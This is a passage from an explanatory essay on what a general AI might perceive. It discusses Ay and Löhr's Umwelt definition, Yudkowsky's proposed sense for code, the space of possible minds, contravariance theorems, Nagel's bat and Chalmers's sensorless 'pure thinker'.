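On O'Regan and Noë's stricter view, perceiving requires learning how signals change when you act. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in the 1960s, in which Paul Bach-y-Rita connected a camera to a grid of vibrating pins on blind people's backs. Those who could move the camera themselves learned to recognise objects and came to experience them as out in front, while those who couldn't move it mostly felt patterns on their skin.

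This supports the idea that action matters for *learning* to perceive. It doesn't show that perceiving always requires action, since a paralysed person can still see and hear. Networks also get a kind of feedback during training, but most of the systems described here can't influence what they receive next. A COVID network can't check whether the marker in the corner is relevant by covering it and looking at the lungs again, so DeGrave and colleagues had to do that kind of test.

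Whether a machine can influence what it senses depends on how people use it, not on how strange its sensors are. A driverless car's software uses lidar readings to decide where to go next, and the readings change as the car moves. Satellites usually just record whatever passes below. But in July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described a test in which a small satellite tilted forward to look along its path, used an onboard network to find the clouds, and decided within about 90 seconds where to point its camera.

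## Arguments about the perceptual world of a general AI

A machine's actions can change what it detects, as when a satellite turns its camera, so a definition of its perceptual world has to cover what it does as well as what it senses. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) gives a mathematical definition of this kind. A future general AI can't be tested now as people and present machines have been, so claims about what it would perceive have to rest on argument, and a precise definition makes those arguments easier to check.

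### When two states of the world count as one

Ay and Löhr start with an outside observer who can tell every state of the world apart. An agent, meaning anything that senses or acts, may not be able to:

two states count as one for an agent if, whatever sequence of actions it takes, both lead to the same sensor readings with the same probabilities

The agent's Umwelt consists of the distinctions that remain after we merge all such states. Suppose the world contains only a closed box, which is either red or blue and either empty or full, so there are four possible states.

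| Agent | What it can tell apart | States left after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour camera | Red from blue | 2 |
| Robot that can't see but can lift the box and feel its weight | Empty from full | 2 |
| Robot that can do both | All four states | 4 |
| Robot that can push the box but has no sensors | Nothing | 1 |

If a robot has to lift a box to learn anything about it, the robot's Umwelt, or perceptual world, depends on what it can do. A camera has an Umwelt although it can't act, while a robot without sensors has none, even though it changes the world. Ay and Löhr wanted this asymmetry because only an outside observer can distinguish the effects of what a robot without sensors does.

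An agent can also fail to distinguish two states of the world, however long it watches. In one of their examples, the world has five states and the agent has a single sensor that reads 0 or 1. In states 1, 4 and 5 the reading is a coin toss, in state 2 it is always 0, and in state 3 it is always 1. State 1 leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, both of those lead to state 4, and states 4 and 5 never change. Someone who knows these rules can tell state 1 from state 4 by which states follow. But from state 1 the agent gets a coin toss, then a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, then more coin tosses, which is the same pattern it would get from state 4.

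Ay and Löhr also prove that, under some technical conditions, there is always a model of the world that uses only the agent's own distinctions and still predicts the agent's sensor readings perfectly. A person or an AI with such a model would never make a wrong prediction that revealed what they were missing.

If an agent's Umwelt is defined by the states it can tell apart, an additional sensor can add distinctions but never remove them. A machine with radar and cameras as good as our eyes could therefore, in principle, distinguish everything we can see and more. But a person using an infrared camera gains distinctions too, so the human Umwelt isn't fixed either.

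The definition is also limited to what an agent *could* distinguish, which may be more than it actually does. A vision-language model may receive a clear picture of a five-legged dog and still answer "four" when asked how many legs it has. Many of the differences that experimenters have found between people and machines are in what they actually distinguish, and better sensors wouldn't remove them.

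### A sense for program code

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposes giving an AI a sense for program code. The idea is named after the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. It depends on the difference between seeing that a room is bright and working out what a number on a radiation meter means.

A programmer can understand a short program, such as one for noughts and crosses, by reading it line by line and working out what the whole program does, but loses track in a long one. An AI with a sense for code would first detect simple features, such as a line that uses a memory address without checking that it is valid, much as our vision detects an edge. It would then detect larger structures, and perhaps qualities such as how cleanly the program divides into parts, across as much of the program as its working memory could hold. Yudkowsky suggested running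 each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and using the results as a kind of picture of what the line does. The AI would think about the program's purpose afterwards.

By his standard, the chess computer Deep Blue had no sense for chess. It examined positions one at a time, without detecting patterns that recurred across its search, and it wasn't part of a larger system that could form concepts from those patterns. Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, had no such sense either, and used ordinary vision and very good concepts instead.

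Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, adds that a sense should make the same thing look the same under different conditions. His example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Natural surfaces reflect light differently in roughly five to seven independent ways, so our three types of colour receptor can't tell all surfaces apart. But natural light varies in only three main ways: in brightness, between sun and shade, and with the height of the sun and the moisture in the air. Three types of receptor are just enough to compensate for these changes, so a leaf still looks green at sunset.

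A sense for code would have to recognise another kind of sameness, between programs that look different but compute the same thing. In the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. One program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two, while another starts with 0 and 1 and repeatedly adds the last two numbers. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to perceive these as the same piece of code, as we see a chess pawn as the same object when it is tilted.

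The two programs differ in how much work they do, though. To get the 30th number after the initial 0, the simplest version of the first program needs 1,346,268 additions and the second needs 29. A sense that showed only what the programs have in common would hide the difference that matters most to anyone waiting for the answer. An AI would need some way to notice both the similarity and the difference, just as we can see that a leaf is green and also that it is evening.

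A more serious objection is that senses work by throwing away detail, while every detail of a program can matter. We can ignore most of the detail in a wall because one part is much like another, but one wrong character in a program can cause a crash or let in an intruder. It may be easy to recognise that some code is meant to find prime numbers, but much harder to notice that it does so incorrectly. It has also been proven that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

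These points rule out a sense that is reliable for all code, but Yudkowsky did not propose one. He thought a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be badly designed, since human vision also works only on the kinds of scene that nature tends to produce. A sense for the code people normally write could be useful and still produce illusions.

In 2002 he expected programmers to design such senses. Networks have since learned layers of features without anyone specifying them, and the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track line length is a modest example of something like a sense for text layout. It supports the idea that a machine can pick up directly what a person would have to count, but it doesn't show that a machine can take in a whole program's structure at a glance.

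### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published *The structure of the space of possible minds*. Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman thought it obvious that minds come in more than one kind. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that this space includes the minds of people, animals, extraterrestrials and creatures that could have evolved but never did, as well as every AI that anyone might build.

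Sloman has mainly used the idea of a space of possible minds to argue for a way of doing research. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he says researchers should study many kinds of mind, natural and artificial, and the requirements each kind meets, which he calls its niche. Others have drawn conclusions from the size of the space. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and argues that there are infinitely many.

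Human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, which is a good reason not to assume that a general AI must perceive as we do. It doesn't follow that a general AI will almost certainly be very unlike us, which would be true only if developers picked designs at random. Nearly all real buildings have doors, for example, even though there are infinitely many possible buildings. We need to know what shapes general AI systems before we can say what kinds of minds they are likely to have.

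The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives an answer for language models. All animals, according to Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, form a single point in the space, or a little cloud, because natural selection shaped them all. Language models come from different pressures:

- Most of their training rewards them for imitating human text.
- Further training rewards them for completing tasks.
- Companies then favour the versions that users like and come back to.

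Karpathy concludes that animals are under pressure to be good at everything because failing at any task can kill them, whereas a language model faces no such threat when it miscounts the r's in "strawberry". He thinks these pressures matter more than differences in materials or learning methods because they determine what animals and models become in the long run.

Applied to perception, Karpathy's argument is that a perceiver learns to detect what is useful to detect. This fits von Uexküll's tick, which gains nothing from seeing a mammal's colour. But the tick has survived for millions of years with a very narrow perceptual world, so a struggle for survival doesn't necessarily produce general abilities, which is a problem for the other half of Karpathy's argument.

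The strawberry example is also weaker than it looks, because the error came mainly from how the text was split into tokens. Commercial pressure can lead developers to fix such gaps once they become embarrassing, so the longest-lasting blind spots may be ones that customers haven't noticed and tests don't measure.

### Few good solutions to a hard problem

A general AI might perceive the world much as people do because both inhabit the same world and face some of the same problems. If a problem is hard enough, only a few ways of solving it will work. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle. A network that has to tell a circle from a square on a plain grey background could look for corners, compare areas or check a few pixels, but one that has to recognise a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs has much less choice.

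Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of this principle. They compare two networks layer by layer, using two standards. In weak alignment, we can calculate one network's numbers from the other's using weighted sums. In strong alignment, the individual units (the parts of a layer that each produce one number) match one to one, apart from their scale. The theorems show that if two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, all the units that the task uses in the first of those layers must also match one to one, even though weak alignment seems much easier to achieve.

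A small example shows why. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero before passing them on. Suppose network A has two units with the values x and y, while network B has x + y and x − y. Before the replacement, we can easily calculate B's numbers from A's. Now take two inputs:

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1, y = 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
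| x = 0, y = −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |

After the replacement, A passes on the same numbers for both inputs but B doesn't, so no formula can turn A's numbers into B's. If the next layer uses these numbers, the two networks will differ there too. So if two networks agree in the next layer, their units can't be mixed up in this way.

The result also gives a minimum for how much must match:

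share of matching units ≥ units the task requires ÷ units in the layer

If a layer has 768 units and no network of the same design can do the task with fewer than 600, at least 78% of the units must match. Yamins and Nayebi then prove that in networks without redundant units, if the final layers agree, the earlier layers must too. There are exceptions, but numbers picked at random would have no chance of producing one.

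However, training doesn't pick numbers at random, and nobody knows whether real networks or brains are free of redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi say both questions need more work. They guess that brains are economical because evolution favours saving energy.

They also point to research in vision, hearing and language showing that networks that perform better at their task tend to predict the activity of brain cells better. In vision, early layers usually match the brain's early visual areas, and later layers match later areas.

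*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) describes a rival and perhaps simpler explanation, in which networks resemble brains because both process natural images and have to recognise objects, and because designers gave some networks a structure that suits images. If this account is right, a machine with different inputs and tasks could resemble brains less. The contravariance theorems don't contradict this, because they apply only to networks that solve the same task.

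Easy tasks seem to leave room for variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings found qualitatively different ways to do tasks such as reproducing a time interval. The principle predicts this if the tasks were easy enough, but without an agreed scale of difficulty, it would be hard to find a result that counted against the principle.

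Living in the same world doesn't by itself make two minds perceive it alike. Ticks and bees live in the same meadows as we do, but they perceive them very differently because they need different things from them. A general AI would, by definition, share many of our mental tasks, so we should expect its perception to resemble ours more than a tick's does. How much more depends on how far those tasks limit the ways they can be solved.

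The task of naming photographs doesn't seem to restrict how networks perceive very much. Ordinary networks do it well using faint patterns that people don't notice, and even robust networks often disagreed with one another about pictures designed to make such networks disagree. The theorems also compare networks only on inputs that belong to the task, so two perceivers could match on every ordinary photograph and still disagree about computed noise.

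A second argument that artificial and human perception will be alike is that machines learn from what people have produced. Karpathy accepts that this blurs his contrast between language models and animals. GPT-4 could reproduce the colour wheel partly because people have written so much about colour. Human labels also determine what counts as an object for a car's software and which words a network can use for a smell.

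As long as developers train AI on human-made material, many of a machine's categories should stay close to ours. This argument is weaker for systems that learn mainly from rewards or raw measurements. Evo 2, for example, learned from DNA sequences that no one had divided into meaningful parts for it.

### What perceiving might be like for a machine

Even if we knew every distinction that a general AI makes, we might not know what perceiving is like for it, or whether it is like anything at all. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this argument about bats in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Bats navigate by the echoes of their own cries. We can study which sizes, distances and textures they can tell apart, and we can imagine flying at dusk and catching insects in our mouths. But imagining this tells us only what it would be like for *us* to behave like bats. Nagel concluded that some facts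 about a bat's experience are beyond us, however much we learn about its brain.

Nagel assumed that bats have experiences because they are mammals and fairly closely related to us. That reasoning doesn't apply to a machine. Ay and Löhr say they don't take the distinctions an agent makes to imply conscious experience, and by their definition even a fixed camera has an Umwelt. Finding out what a machine can detect doesn't answer Shanahan's question of how consciousness is distributed through the space of possible minds.

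Nagel allowed that the structure of perception might be easier to describe objectively than its feel. Experiments can measure this structure by having subjects pick the odd one out or rate the similarity of two colours. The results can show that a machine places orange between red and yellow, as people do, but not whether it experiences any of these colours. We can therefore study a machine's perceptual world without deciding whether it is conscious, but we shouldn't treat a human-like colour wheel as evidence that it is.

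### Thinking without senses

A general AI might also manage with very few senses. Several critics of language models have argued that real thought requires senses, and that these models have none. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar "floating man", who comes into existence in mid-air and sees and feels nothing, but is still aware that he exists.

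Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, could do arithmetic, prove that there are infinitely many primes, think "I think" and speculate about what causes its thoughts. We can conceive of such a being, so he takes it to be possible unless someone finds a reason it isn't. One possible reason he considers is that all concepts consist partly of sensory representations, which he finds plausible for "red" but not for "two". He admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. For instance, we could discover that all thought depends on some hidden process that requires senses, although he sees no good candidate for one at present.

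On his account, a pure thinker could not fully understand "red", "loud" or "painful", and it might grasp space only as a mathematical structure. If it could also exchange messages, it could learn about particular things such as water or Barack Obama, much as we learn about people we have never met, but it would still know red only second-hand.

Whether a language model has a sense depends on the definition of "sense". Text is an input from outside the model, but it arguably doesn't qualify if a sense also requires rich experience or picture-like representations.

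In 2002, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view, arguing that minds build concepts from sensory patterns and that early AI had failed partly because researchers left the senses out. The success of language models trained mostly on text is evidence against this, unless text counts as a sense. Chalmers notes that versions of GPT-4 with and without images usually scored similarly on standard exams. He also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours in almost the same way as models trained with images.

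A machine could reason well even if its perceptual world were narrow, but Chalmers's argument doesn't show that a general AI could do without senses altogether. People's mental work includes reading X-rays, checking drawings and noticing that a customer looks confused. A system that does most of this work needs pictures and sound, or someone to describe them, and a description leaves out whatever the describer didn't notice.

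### Which differences could disappear

Karpathy distinguishes the pressures that shape language models from the way developers currently build them. In his description, a typical model today starts from fixed weights, processes some tokens and stops, while an animal keeps learning all its life. Several differences between people and machines come from details like these, and we shouldn't assume they will apply to every future system.

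Language models that read text as tokens, which often contain several letters, have miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Google's ByT5, from 2021, instead reads text one byte at a time, so it receives each r separately. Most developers still use tokens because they make the text shorter, so it takes less computation to process. A general AI could work either way, so we can learn very little about it from the strawberry mistake.

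Still pictures are already optional, since many models accept video and some networks select where to look. Fixed weights are harder to give up, because a network that keeps adjusting its weights tends to lose older skills as it learns new ones. However, networks have learned from a child's video in a single pass when they could store some earlier frames.

A preference for texture over shape once seemed typical of machine vision, but it largely disappeared when developers changed the training pictures. It would therefore have been a mistake in 2018 to predict that a general AI would see a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

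Other differences come from design choices that are possible with any software. For example, designers can give a machine sensors that people lack, such as radar. Yudkowsky listed new senses first among the likely advantages of other minds over ours. People can use instruments, but we have to turn the readings into pictures, sounds or numbers that suit our existing senses, while a network can learn from the readings directly.

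Machines can also share what they sense. Yudkowsky expected advanced AIs to exchange memories and skills in the form in which they store them. This would be easiest between identical copies, because each would interpret the same numbers in the same way. In the example of the box, the camera and the lifting robot can each tell apart only two states, but together they have the information to distinguish all four. A system of thousands of copies that shared information this way would have no single point of view in the ordinary sense.

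But a system can pool information without perceiving with it. Ay and Löhr point out that when one sensor detects that a box is red and another detects that it is full, it follows that the box is both, but the system may have no part that responds to full red boxes. Someone has to build that part, or training has to produce it. Cruise's taxi had recorded several clues that a pedestrian was underneath it, but its software didn't put them together.

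Speed is a third way in which a general AI's perception could differ from ours. Yudkowsky puts a nerve cell's maximum at about 200 signals a second, while a computer chip can carry out billions of steps. The ratio exaggerates the difference, since a brain does many things at once and a chip needs many steps to imitate them. But a machine with a fast enough camera and processor could respond to changes too fast for us to see clearly, or compare pictures taken years apart as easily as two frames of a film.

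Animals already differ in how fast a movement they can detect. Von Uexküll described an experiment in which a snail tried to climb onto a stick that was moving back and forth four times a second, apparently because the snail couldn't detect movement that fast.

Developers may not use these freedoms. Extra sensors cost money, as the disagreement between Tesla and Waymo shows, and most paid work involves documents, screens and conversations designed for human eyes and ears. A general AI built for an office might therefore take in little besides text, pictures and sound. The same system connected to a power grid or a network of telescopes could have a very different perceptual world, without being any more or less intelligent.
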